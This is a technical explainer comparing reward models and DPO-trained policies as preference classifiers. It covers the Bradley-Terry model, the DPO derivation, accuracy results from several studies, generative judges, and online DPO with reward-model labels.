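# Reward models and policies as preference classifiers, and the use of a learned critic to label a model's own samples

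## What does it mean to use a reward model or a policy to classify preferences?

Developers train a language model in two broad phases. Pre-training teaches it to predict the next word across a very large amount of text, and post-training teaches it to answer questions acceptably. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides post-training into instruction tuning on example answers, preference fine-tuning on judgements about which answers are better, and reinforcement learning on problems with verifiable answers. Preference fine-tuning is used for qualities that are hard to define with rules, such as style and tone.

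Researchers call the language model under training the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that picks an action in a given situation. The prompt x is the situation and the whole response y is the action, so π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

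### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Preference training uses *preference pairs*, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label marking the preferred one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey, gives a real example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source, and the human judge preferred that answer. The label records only the choice, not how much better the second answer was or whether the judge liked the correct name, the caution or the extra length.

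To turn such choices into scores, most methods rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It gives every item a score r and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Adding 100 to every score doesn't change the predictions, so preference labels can only determine scores relative to one another. The model also rests on the assumption that one scale underlies all the choices and that disagreement between judges is noise around that scale.

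### Two ways to compute the score

The Bradley-Terry model doesn't specify how to compute r. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares the two usual ways to do so, both of which start from the same language model.

A *reward model*, also called an explicit reward model, replaces the layer that predicts the next token with a layer that outputs one number. The network reads the prompt and the whole response and condenses them into a hidden state h, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in a model such as Mistral 7B). The new layer multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

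r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

Training adjusts the weights u and, usually, the whole network beneath them.

A policy needs no new layer. Its *implicit reward* compares the probability it now gives a response with the probability under a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Here β is a fixed positive number. The score is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if training has made it less likely, so it measures the change in probability rather than the probability itself. Suppose the reference model gives response a a log-probability of −82 and response b one of −57, and the trained policy gives them −80 and −60. The trained policy is still far more likely to write b, but its log-ratios are +2 for a and −3 for b, so as a classifier it ranks a higher.

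Both kinds of score can go into the same logistic loss, which is the negative log of the probability that Bradley-Terry gives to the observed label. With y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the rejected one, the loss on a pair is:

L = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

When r is the linear score, this is the standard loss for a reward model. Using the implicit reward instead gives the loss for *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model.

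Suppose a person preferred a in the pair above. A reward model scores the responses 1.2 and 0.4. The policy's log-ratios are +2 and −3, and β is 0.1.

| | Score of a | Score of b | Difference | P(a preferred to b) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Policy | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 0.1 × (−3) = −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 |

Both classify the pair correctly. The reward model is a little more confident, but that alone doesn't show which is the better classifier, because β scales the policy's scores. At β = 0.5 the same log-ratios would give 0.92 without changing the order of the two responses.

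### Where the DPO loss comes from

It may look arbitrary to call a log-ratio a reward. The justification comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, who started from the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF works in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model to the preference pairs. They then let the policy generate responses, score these with the reward model, and adjust the policy to maximize

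average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. Without this penalty, the policy could drift towards responses on which the reward model is no longer accurate.

This objective has an exact solution for any reward function r:

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

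In words, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward, and then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it is a sum over every possible response to the prompt. But the equation can be turned round. Taking logs and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

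The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. What remains is a preference probability written entirely in terms of two policies. Rafailov and colleagues then put the policy in training in the place of the optimal one and fitted it to the labels by maximum likelihood:

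L_DPO = −log σ( β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

They also proved, under mild assumptions, that this form can represent every preference pattern that Bradley-Terry allows. Any reward function can be written as a log-ratio after adding a term that depends only on the prompt, and this term changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy.

Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that depends on how wrong the policy's current ranking is. For the pair in the table, the weight is 0.38. It would be 0.62 if the policy had ranked the two responses the other way round by the same margin. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

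DPO was attractive mostly for practical reasons. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that classic RLHF keeps four models in memory at once, while DPO keeps two. The trained policy could also serve as a preference classifier, which was a by-product of the derivation.

### Accuracy, best-of-N and the source of the responses

The usual measure of such a classifier is *ranking accuracy*, the share of held-out preference pairs in which it scores the preferred response higher. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half, so guessing gives 50%. Accuracy ignores the size of the gap between the scores, and it depends on which pairs are used. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that benchmark accuracy can mislead when the benchmark's responses differ much from those the policy produces in training.

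A related use is *best-of-N* sampling, in which the policy generates N responses to a prompt and a scorer keeps the one it rates highest, without changing the policy's weights. This is harder than a single comparison because one overrated response is enough to displace the best one. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models on diverse preferences, the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored 70.0% on pairs but 49.2% on best-of-N selection. The implicit reward of a DPO-trained policy, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO, scored 55.4% and 31.1%. The two models learned from different labels, so the gap between them is not a fair comparison of the two scoring methods.

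An *on-policy sample* is a response drawn from the current version of the policy. *Offline* training uses a set of pairs fixed in advance, as standard DPO does. In *online* training, the policy keeps generating new responses, which are labeled or scored during training. Online DPO applies the DPO loss to pairs of these new responses. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) isolated this difference in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* by using the same loss function for both and changing only the source of the responses.

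According to the survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), however, the field has no unified definition of "online" and "offline", and some researchers class even RLHF as offline if its reward model stays fixed. The terms are less confusing when applied separately to the responses and the labels. *D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard RLHF pipeline as online with respect to the policy, whose samples are always fresh, but not with respect to preferences, which people gave once, on responses from an earlier model.

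### Three claims that are easy to merge

People who say that a reward model "works better" than a policy trained directly on the labels may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

The narrowest claim is that a reward model classifies preferences more accurately than a policy trained on the same preference pairs. It is also the easiest to test, by comparing their accuracy on unseen pairs. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* that reward models often rank better, mainly on data unlike the training set.

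*Fewer labels for equal accuracy.* Here the target accuracy is fixed, and the number of labels needed to reach it varies. This claim follows from the previous one only if the reward model is more accurate at every dataset size, which a comparison at a single size cannot establish. The size of the accuracy gap also does not show how many labels are saved. A two-point lead may save many labels where accuracy rises slowly with more data, but few where it rises steeply.

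*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) constructs a case that shows how much less data a reward learner could need than DPO in principle. The true reward depends on only k out of d features of a response, and the learner sees n samples. DPO's error is at least on the order of d/n, while a reward learner that exploits the sparsity can reduce its error to about k log d / n. With 10 relevant features out of 10,000, these are roughly 10,000/n and 92/n, ignoring constants and smaller factors. The task was built to separate the two methods, so the result proves that a gap can exist but is little evidence of its size on real preferences.

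Experiments on saving labels often measure the quality of the policy's output rather than the classifier's accuracy. Singhal and colleagues, for example, fix a *label budget*, the total number of *gold labels* a method may use, and compare how good a policy each method produces within that budget. Gold labels are those given by the person or scoring function that training is supposed to satisfy.

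Developers ultimately want a better final policy, and this is the goal least closely tied to accuracy. The link is fairly direct in best-of-N sampling, since a scorer that ranks every pair correctly always keeps the best response. In reinforcement learning, however, even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily slowly, as Razin and colleagues proved in their paper on reward models as teachers. This happens when the responses the policy is likely to produce all get nearly the same score. Even if the reward model ranks them correctly, training then shifts the policy towards the better ones almost imperceptibly. The lower bound on training time grows as the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes the bound ten times longer, other things equal.

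Tang and colleagues found that policies trained offline classified pairs better than policies trained online but wrote worse responses. Similarly, *RewardBench 2* (2025), a broad accuracy benchmark, suggests that reward models need good accuracy for strong RLHF training, but that accuracy alone is not enough.

The narrowest claim, that a reward model and a DPO policy differ in how accurately they classify unseen preferences, is also the hardest to explain. The two can start from the same language model, learn from the same pairs and minimize the same loss. If both can represent the right answer exactly and data are unlimited, RLHF and DPO even arrive at equally good policies, as Shi and colleagues set out. The two classifiers differ only in the last step, where the reward model computes its score from the hidden state and the DPO policy computes it from the probabilities of the tokens. Razin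 and colleagues, in their work on implicit rewards, call the resulting gap in accuracy "puzzling".

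## Does a reward model predict preferences better than a policy trained on the same labels?

A reward model usually predicts preferences better than a policy trained on the same labels, by a few percentage points, when the test pairs come from a different source than the training pairs. On new pairs from the training dataset, results conflict across experiments, and on mathematics and code the policy sometimes ranks better. The two most detailed tests that trained both on the same labels differed greatly in how much training data they used.

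### Training on whole datasets

Lin and colleagues took three instruction-tuned language models, Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B (sizes in billions of parameters), and trained each one as a reward model and as a DPO policy on one of three preference datasets. HH-RLHF contains about 115,000 human judgements of conversations with an AI assistant, and Arena contains about 22,000 human choices between two chatbots. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 judged responses from several language models, so a classifier that does well on it predicts GPT-4's preferences and only indirectly people's.

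Each classifier then ranked held-out pairs from its own dataset and pairs from five others, which included summaries of Reddit posts and answers to questions researched on the web. The accuracies below are percentages averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Training data | Same dataset: reward model | Same dataset: policy | Other datasets: reward model | Other datasets: policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
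| Gemma-2B | Arena | 75.3 | 74.6 | 62.2 | 59.2 |
| Gemma-2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8 | 70.8 | 64.1 | 59.7 |
| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 77.5 | 74.8 | 65.6 | 62.0 |
| Gemma-7B | Arena | 79.1 | 81.2 | 65.3 | 64.3 |
| Gemma-7B | HH-RLHF | 71.7 | 75.3 | 68.3 | 66.3 |
| Gemma-7B | UltraFeedback | 82.5 | 79.9 | 69.0 | 67.7 |
| Mistral-7B | Arena | 78.8 | 81.1 | 64.6 | 62.6 |
| Mistral-7B | HH-RLHF | 72.3 | 70.7 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
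| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 81.6 | 81.7 | 69.2 | 66.4 |

The reward model was more accurate than the policy in 52% of the experiments on pairs from the training dataset, roughly a tie, and in over 90% of those on other datasets. Across all the tests on unfamiliar data, the policy was 3 points less accurate on average and 7 points less accurate at worst.

Both classifiers are much less accurate on data unlike their training data. Averaged over the nine rows, the reward models fall from 76.6% to 66.3% and the policies from 76.7% to 63.5%. Accuracy on familiar data also doesn't reliably predict which classifier will be more accurate on other data. For example, the Gemma-7B policy trained on HH-RLHF was 3.6 points more accurate than its reward model on HH-RLHF but 2 points less accurate on everything else.

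Those averages include exceptions. When Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on Arena, the policy was about a point ahead of the reward model on UltraFeedback and on Nectar, another chat dataset. When they trained the same model on HH-RLHF, the policy was about 5 points behind on Arena and Nectar but slightly ahead on the summaries.

Moving to another dataset changes both the prompts and the responses, so Lin and colleagues also changed them one at a time, using Gemma-2B. To change only the responses, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts, generated new responses with two versions of Llama 3 8B and had GPT-4 label them. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles, which the same annotators had labelled. The reward model predicted preferences better than the policy in both tests. The test with new responses is closest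 to online training, where a critic must judge the output of a policy that keeps changing.

### Training on 2,000 pairs or fewer

Razin and colleagues used much less data and more models. They trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. In a second experiment they used 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of solutions to math problems. After five passes through the data, both classifiers ranked more than 99% of the training pairs correctly, so a gap on new pairs can't be due to one classifier fitting the training data less well.

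The test pairs fell into three groups. The first came from the training dataset. The second had similar content in different words. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4.1 produced this group by paraphrasing the test responses or translating them into French and Spanish. The third came from another domain. For models trained on UltraFeedback, the third group consisted of RewardMATH and the mathematics and code pairs in *RewardBench* (2024), a public benchmark for reward models. For models trained on RewardMATH, the mathematics pairs in *RewardBench* counted as the second group, and its chat and code pairs as the third.

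| Training data | Test pairs | Reward model (%) | Policy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Reworded or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Other mathematics pairs | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

With UltraFeedback training, the reward model led the policy by more than 10 points on familiar data, and it led in all 18 runs. The lead was about as large on paraphrased responses (68.7% against 57.9%), but it shrank to 5 points in Spanish and 3 in French. The gap was widest on other mathematics pairs, where the reward model was nearly perfect and the policy was close to guessing. Razin and colleagues attribute both results to the policy's dependence on exact wording.

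The policies' lead on mathematics and code is equally real in these data, but uneven. Most of it comes from the benchmark's mathematics pairs, on which the policies scored 73.7% and the chat-trained reward models 51.3%. The policies led 83.0% to 75.4% on code, and the two tied at 59% on RewardMATH.

After training on mathematics, both classifiers ranked fewer than half of the UltraFeedback chat pairs correctly. The policy did better than the reward model on code, with 74.0% accuracy against 60.4%.

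Each test set contained only 200 pairs, so each pair counts for half a percentage point. All the runs used the same test pairs, so repeating the training can't average out an unrepresentative sample. These limitations matter for the smaller gaps but little for a 10-point gap that appears in every run.

Razin and colleagues also measured the gap between the two scores in each pair, relative to the overall spread of that classifier's scores. The gap was wider for the reward models in all six rows, including RewardMATH, where it was 1.60 against 1.38 although accuracy was equal. The same group's work on reward models as teachers showed that reinforcement learning is slow when scores lie close together, so a reward model could be more useful even when the two classifiers are equally accurate. A wider gap doesn't help when the ranking is wrong, as it often was when the chat-trained reward models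 scored mathematics.

### Why one study finds a tie on familiar data and the other a gap

Part of the disagreement comes from averaging over datasets. On UltraFeedback alone, the Gemma reward models of Lin and colleagues also beat the policies on familiar data, by 2.7 and 2.6 points, and only Mistral-7B tied. The policies did slightly better on HH-RLHF and Arena, which produced the overall tie. People labelled those two datasets and GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, but one GPT-4-labelled dataset isn't enough to show that the source of the labels made the difference. On UltraFeedback, the two studies differ mainly in the size of the gap, which is under 3 points in Lin and colleagues' study and over 10 in the other.

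One possible explanation is the amount of data. Lin and colleagues trained on roughly 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs, about fifty times as many as Razin and colleagues did. If reward models need fewer labels, their advantage should shrink as the number of labels grows. But few labels alone don't produce a gap. Singhal and colleagues trained reward models and DPO policies on the same 1,600 pairs and found similar accuracies.

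Those 1,600-pair models differ from the ones in Razin's experiment in when training stopped. Singhal and colleagues trained for up to five passes and chose the settings by accuracy on held-out pairs. Lin and colleagues also tuned each classifier separately for held-out accuracy, and settled on one pass for the reward model and two for the policy. In their search with Gemma-7B, the policy at the chosen learning rate and β reached 78.1% after one pass and 80.5% after two, while the best reward model reached 81.4%. Stopping both after one pass would have widened the gap from 0.9 points to 3.3.

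Razin and colleagues instead ran five passes for every model, until both classifiers had almost memorized the training pairs. They repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B with other learning rates and β values and found the same pattern, so a poor choice of those two settings is unlikely to be the cause. Training for too long could still hurt a policy more than a reward model. Since neither team varied dataset size, number of passes and source of labels one at a time, their results don't show how much each contributes.

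The studies' results also conflict on mathematics and code. Lin and colleagues tested their Gemma-2B classifiers on *RewardBench*, whose reasoning category includes both subjects. After training on UltraFeedback, the reward model scored 83.0% in that category and the policy 71.7%, the reverse of what Razin and colleagues found. The reward model also led after training on HH-RLHF, by 70.3% to 65.0%. The policy led only after training on Arena, the smallest of the three datasets, by 73.6% to 62.0%. These results would fit the idea that the policy's advantage on mathematics and code shrinks as the number of chat labels grows, but the support is weak because the datasets also differ in content and the test covered a single small model.

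### Changing the number of labels

Shi and colleagues varied the number of labels. They first fine-tuned GPT-2-large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters, on 5,000 question-and-answer examples. From this model, they trained reward models and DPO policies on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that records separately which response is better and which is safer. Both kinds of model used the same training settings and ranked at least 85% of their training pairs correctly. As the number of pairs fell, the reward models came to outperform the policies on both kinds of label.

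This is the direction that Shi and colleagues' theory predicts for rewards that depend on only a few features. Razin and colleagues object that the proof relies on unusual forms of reward model and an estimation method tailored to the reward it assumes. The experiment used ordinary training, but it covers only one small, old model and one dataset, and Shi and colleagues list the size of their models as a limitation. The experiment also doesn't show how many more labels a policy would need to match a reward model, such as 6,000 labels instead of 3,000.

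Singhal and colleagues asked a related question in the appendix to their paper: how fast does each classifier adjust when the responses change and only a handful of new labels is available? They used three artificial tasks in which a known formula supplies the gold labels:

- *Word Collector* rewards a short response for each of 30 common words it contains.
- *Contrastive Distillation* rewards text that a larger language model finds likely and a smaller one finds unlikely.
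- *Unique Nouns* counts the different nouns in a short response.

They trained a reward model and a DPO model on the same initial pairs, and the two were equally accurate on held-out pairs of the same kind. They then took new responses from the first 6.25% of a policy's training run and gave each classifier 5 or 50 labelled pairs of these responses, repeating this with five random draws. They tested both classifiers on 250 other pairs from the same stretch of training ("early") and 250 from the next 6.25% ("later").

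| Classifier | New pairs | Word Collector: early / later (%) | Contrastive Distillation: early / later (%) | Unique Nouns: early / later (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0 | 60 / 57 | 43 / 53 | 48 / 48 |
| Reward model | 5 | 61 / 59.5 | 57 / 57 | 56.5 / 56 |
| Reward model | 50 | 62 / 60 | 57 / 55 | 56 / 56 |
| DPO model | 0 | 56 / 56 | 44 / 44 | 54 / 41 |
| DPO model | 5 | 56 / 56 | 44 / 44 | 54 / 41 |
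| DPO model | 50 | 56.5 / 56 | 44 / 44 | 54 / 41 |

Five pairs improved the reward model by 14 points on early Contrastive Distillation responses and by 8.5 points on early Unique Nouns responses. Going from 5 pairs to 50 added almost nothing. The DPO model's only change in the table was half a point.

Singhal and colleagues call these results "initial, though not conclusive", with good reason. The models behind these tasks had only 125 million parameters, and every accuracy is within 12 points of guessing. With 250 test pairs, chance alone can shift a score by about 3 points either way. Reversing every choice the reward model made before would produce the same change as its largest gain, from 43% to 57%, so the five pairs may have corrected the direction of a weak cue without teaching the model anything new. The DPO model barely moved, possibly because the training steps were too small to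 reorder any pairs, in which case a higher learning rate might have narrowed the difference. When Singhal and colleagues used the two kinds of model as critics over whole training runs, the resulting policies did about equally well.

### Larger models and public benchmarks

The results so far come from models of up to 8 billion parameters. One comparison at 13 billion had the opposite result, with the policies scoring higher than the reward models. *RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for how well classifiers detect subtle errors and resist differences in style, includes a test of released models from the Tulu 2.5 series. For each of four preference datasets, the series has a reward model and a DPO policy trained on the same data. The policies' reference model is the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2. The policies scored 62.1%, 59.9%, 58.8% and 57.5%, and the matching reward models scored 60.1%, 56.9%,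 54.1% and 52.2%.

The policy led on all four datasets, by 2 to 5 points. The paper's explanation is a hypothesis that measuring a response against the reference model improves the policy's score. The reversal may have nothing to do with model size, because the benchmark also changed. Pairs with subtle errors and misleading style could suit the policy better than the chat and summary pairs that Lin and colleagues used.

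Reward models do better in more recent figures for released models, but these models weren't all trained on the same labels. On *RMGAP*, the DPO-trained Tulu 3 policy also trailed two older reward models, InternLM2-7B-Reward by 6.5 points and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B by about 9. The Skywork and Tulu models both descend from Llama 3.1 8B, so model size doesn't explain the difference between them. It could come from the labels or from how their developers chose the final version.

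The choice of version matters because the version of a policy that classifies preferences most accurately isn't necessarily the one that writes the best responses. In an experiment on HH-RLHF, *Ultra-DPO* (2026) tracked a DPO policy as it moved away from its reference model. The policy's accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising, while its win rate against the reference model peaked and then fell. A developer who releases the version that writes best may therefore release a weaker classifier than the same training run could have produced. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by tuning for accuracy.

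The *RewardBench* leaderboard ranks reward models and DPO policies together on 2,985 prompts covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, whatever data their developers used. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, take its results to show that DPO models are competitive with ordinary reward models. Razin and colleagues cite the same benchmark as evidence that implicit rewards generalize worse. The rankings can't settle which reading is right, since a model may rank highly because it was trained on better labels.

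A high score on RewardBench is also weak evidence that a reward model is useful. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top models, higher scores on the benchmark went with worse results after RLHF. Its successor, *RewardBench 2*, uses newly collected human prompts, and its scores correlate closely with later performance. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes the new benchmark as having 1,865 cases in six categories: factuality, focus, mathematics, precise instruction following, safety and ties. Outside the ties category, a model must pick one good response out of four, so guessing yields 25%. If a model ranked the good response above any one bad response 80% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would rank the good response above all three only 51% of the time. The format may therefore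 explain some of the drop in scores.

The comparisons that train both models on the same labels cover sizes from 125 million to 13 billion parameters. At sizes up to 8 billion, the reward model has predicted preferences better than the policy on unfamiliar chat data and reworded responses in several model families. At 13 billion, the only evidence is from one set of released models on one benchmark, where the policy did better. The leading models of 2026 are larger than any of these, and whether the reward model would still do better at that size is an open question.

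### Reward models that write out a judgement

A *generative reward model* keeps the language model's normal output layer. It takes the prompt and both responses as input, then generates a verdict on which response is better, with or without reasoning first. Its preference comes from the probability of that verdict, whereas an implicit reward comes from the probability of the response being judged.

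Mahan and colleagues trained such judges from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 61,000 pairs in their version of UltraFeedback. For the judge that reasons, they sampled written judgements of the labelled pairs and checked whether each verdict matched the label. They then applied the DPO loss, treating judgements with correct verdicts as preferred and those with wrong verdicts as rejected. This method uses the same gold labels as a reward model would, but it trains the model to write reasoning that leads to the right choice.

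In one example, the user asked for two species that live in the ocean. One response named dolphins and sharks, and the other listed sharks, whales and dolphins. The untrained model favoured the longer list for its detail. The trained judge chose the two-species response because the user had asked for two.

On new UltraFeedback pairs, the untrained model was right 52.3% of the time when it gave only a verdict and 67.8% when it reasoned first. After training, the judges scored 73% to 74% with or without reasoning, about the same as an ordinary reward model. On *RewardBench*, the judge that reasoned scored 81.9% and the judge that gave only a verdict scored 78.9%, both higher than the reward model.

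The contrast was sharper after training on UltraInteract, a dataset of step-by-step solutions in mathematics, code and logic. Ordinary reward models did best on new pairs from that dataset, scoring about 94%, compared with 90.2% for the reasoning judge. On the reasoning pairs of the public benchmark, the standard Bradley-Terry reward model scored below chance, while the judge scored 87.2%. A reward model may therefore be more accurate than a DPO policy on unfamiliar data and still have low accuracy.

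These judges take more compute to run. The accuracies come from a majority vote over 32 written judgements for each pair, and Mahan and colleagues report that voting adds 1.6 points on UltraFeedback and 3.8 on the public benchmark. The 3.8-point gain is larger than the reasoning judge's 3-point lead over the judge that gives only a verdict.

Razin and colleagues compared a simple generative judge with the implicit reward of a DPO policy, which Mahan and colleagues didn't test. They asked the model whether a response was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as the response's score. With the same 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, this judge reached 71.4% on familiar data, 66.6% on reworded or translated responses and 61.6% on mathematics and code. The last two figures are within a point of the reward model's but far from the policy's, which were 60.2% and 72.0%. So a classifier can keep the language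 model's output layer and still behave like a reward model, as long as its score doesn't depend on the probability of the response itself.

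## Is the advantage there because judging a response is easier than producing one?

Judging a response may be easier than writing one, which could explain why policies trained with the help of a reward model write better than policies trained directly on the labels. It is a weaker explanation for the reward model's higher accuracy, because a policy can learn to rank responses it can't write.

Computer scientists call this difference in difficulty a *generation-verification gap*. For example, checking a completed sudoku takes a minute or two, while solving one requires a search. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proposes that preference training often involves such a gap, and that the gap explains why reward models succeed. The paper starts from a proof that, under ideal conditions, training a reward model first has no benefit.

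### Why both routes should end at the same policy

The direct route is DPO, and the two-stage route is RLHF. To keep the algebra short, Swamy and colleagues first drop the reference model and set β to 1, so that a policy scores a response by its log-probability:

r_π(x, y) = log π(y | x)

Suppose that reward models can represent exactly the same functions as these policy scores. The two routes then lead to the same policy, in three steps:

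1. Both methods minimize the same Bradley-Terry loss over the same set of functions, so they find the same minimum. If π̂ is the policy that direct training finds, the best reward model is r̂(x, y) = log π̂(y | x).
2. The reinforcement learning stage maximizes the average reward plus the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over responses. The exact solution gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r̂(x, y)).
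3. Since r̂ is the logarithm of π̂, this probability is proportional to π̂(y | x), which already sums to one. Reinforcement learning therefore returns π̂.

A second theorem covers training with a reference model and also assumes that the policy network can represent the best of all possible policies. Both theorems hold for any number of labels, whichever responses they cover, but they require each stage to find its exact optimum.

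Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence has another condition. If the reference model strongly favours the rejected response, the penalty for moving away from it can outweigh the reward, and the best policy under RLHF still gives the rejected response the higher probability. The preferred response comes out ahead only if

log π_ref(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_l | x) > −( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) / β

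If a reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −82 and the rejected one −57, then with β at 0.1 the true rewards must differ by more than 2.5 to overcome the deficit of 25. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF pursue different objectives when this condition fails. But the derivation by Rafailov and colleagues uses only the change relative to the reference model, and its algebra holds whether or not the condition is met. The condition bears more on whether the shared optimum is a good policy than on whether the two methods share it. In practice, though, DPO's updates weaken as the policy improves on the reference model, so training may stall while the rejected response is still more likely.

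Swamy and colleagues also give a more general argument against the detour. A *silver label* is a preference label that a learned critic, such as a reward model, gives to a pair of responses at no annotation cost. By the data processing inequality, processing data can't add information about its source. A reward model gets its information from the gold labels and from the language model it started as, and DPO has access to both. So when the reward model labels fresh samples from the policy, these silver labels add no information about human preferences. With unlimited computing power, developers wouldn't need the samples, because they could calculate the best policy for a known reward function directly.

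This argument limits what a perfect learner could gain. Real training may not extract all the information in the gold labels, in which case silver labels could still help by spreading that information over more useful examples.

### The reward model improves the policy anyway

To test the theory, Swamy and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open language models, to summarize Reddit posts. They fine-tuned each model on about 117,000 example summaries, then used about 93,000 human preference pairs to train both a DPO policy and a reward model from the same checkpoint.

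In the online DPO experiment, a starting policy generated 25 summaries per prompt, and the reward model ranked them. The top and bottom summaries for each prompt formed a new preference pair, and the policy was then trained on these pairs with the same loss and settings as in offline DPO. All the samples were drawn once, before this training began, so the method is less "online" than procedures that keep sampling from the policy as it changes.

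GPT-4o compared the resulting summaries with ones written by people. The win rates below, in percent, are averages over three training runs and come from a later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, submitted to ICLR 2026.

| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Example summaries only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO, one pass | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | – |
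| Online DPO, starting from the model trained on examples | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO policy | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Swamy and colleagues found that online DPO beat offline DPO by about 6 points when both started from the same model and trained for the same number of steps. Online DPO also improved a policy already trained on the human labels. At 1.4 billion parameters, a second pass through the human pairs added 2.5 points, while the same amount of training on silver labels from the reward model added 9.6.

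The evaluation used 600 prompts, so chance could shift a single win rate by about 2 points. That is too little to explain the 9.6-point gain, but it could explain the difference between the two online results at 2.8 billion parameters. GPT-4o's preferences are also unlikely to explain the gain. Swamy and colleagues calculated the training objective, which rewards fitting the human labels and penalizes distance from the reference model, and it improved too.

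Some of the gain may come from a larger difference in quality within the silver-labelled pairs. Each of these pairs contrasts the best and worst of 25 summaries, while the human-labelled pairs contrast two summaries that nobody selected for being far apart in quality.

In the original version of the paper, Swamy and colleagues also trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the human-labeled dataset, and the lead of online DPO stayed roughly constant at 10 to 12 points. The later version omits this experiment and reports a lead of only about 6 points on the full dataset, so the size of the advantage on this task is uncertain.

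In its simplest form, the idea that reward models save labels predicts that the lead shrinks as labels accumulate, so a constant lead fits it poorly. Swamy and colleagues expect the lead to vanish only with unlimited data and infer that summarization needs far more labels than the dataset contains. That may be right, but their explanation is compatible with both a constant lead and a shrinking one, so observing either gives it little support.

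### Did the reward model also rank better?

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* compares three classifiers on held-out human preferences: the reward model, the DPO policy, and a policy trained without a reference model, which scores a response by its scaled log-probability.

| Classifier | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.593 | 0.610 |
| Policy without a reference model | 0.567 | 0.598 |
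| DPO policy | 0.526 | 0.545 |

The paper describes these figures both as accuracy and as likelihood, the probability the classifier gives to the human choice. Likelihood is the better reading because, according to the evaluation notes, the figures come from the loss. β scales the policy's scores and was only 0.05 here, so a DPO policy could rank every pair correctly and still have a likelihood as low as 0.526.

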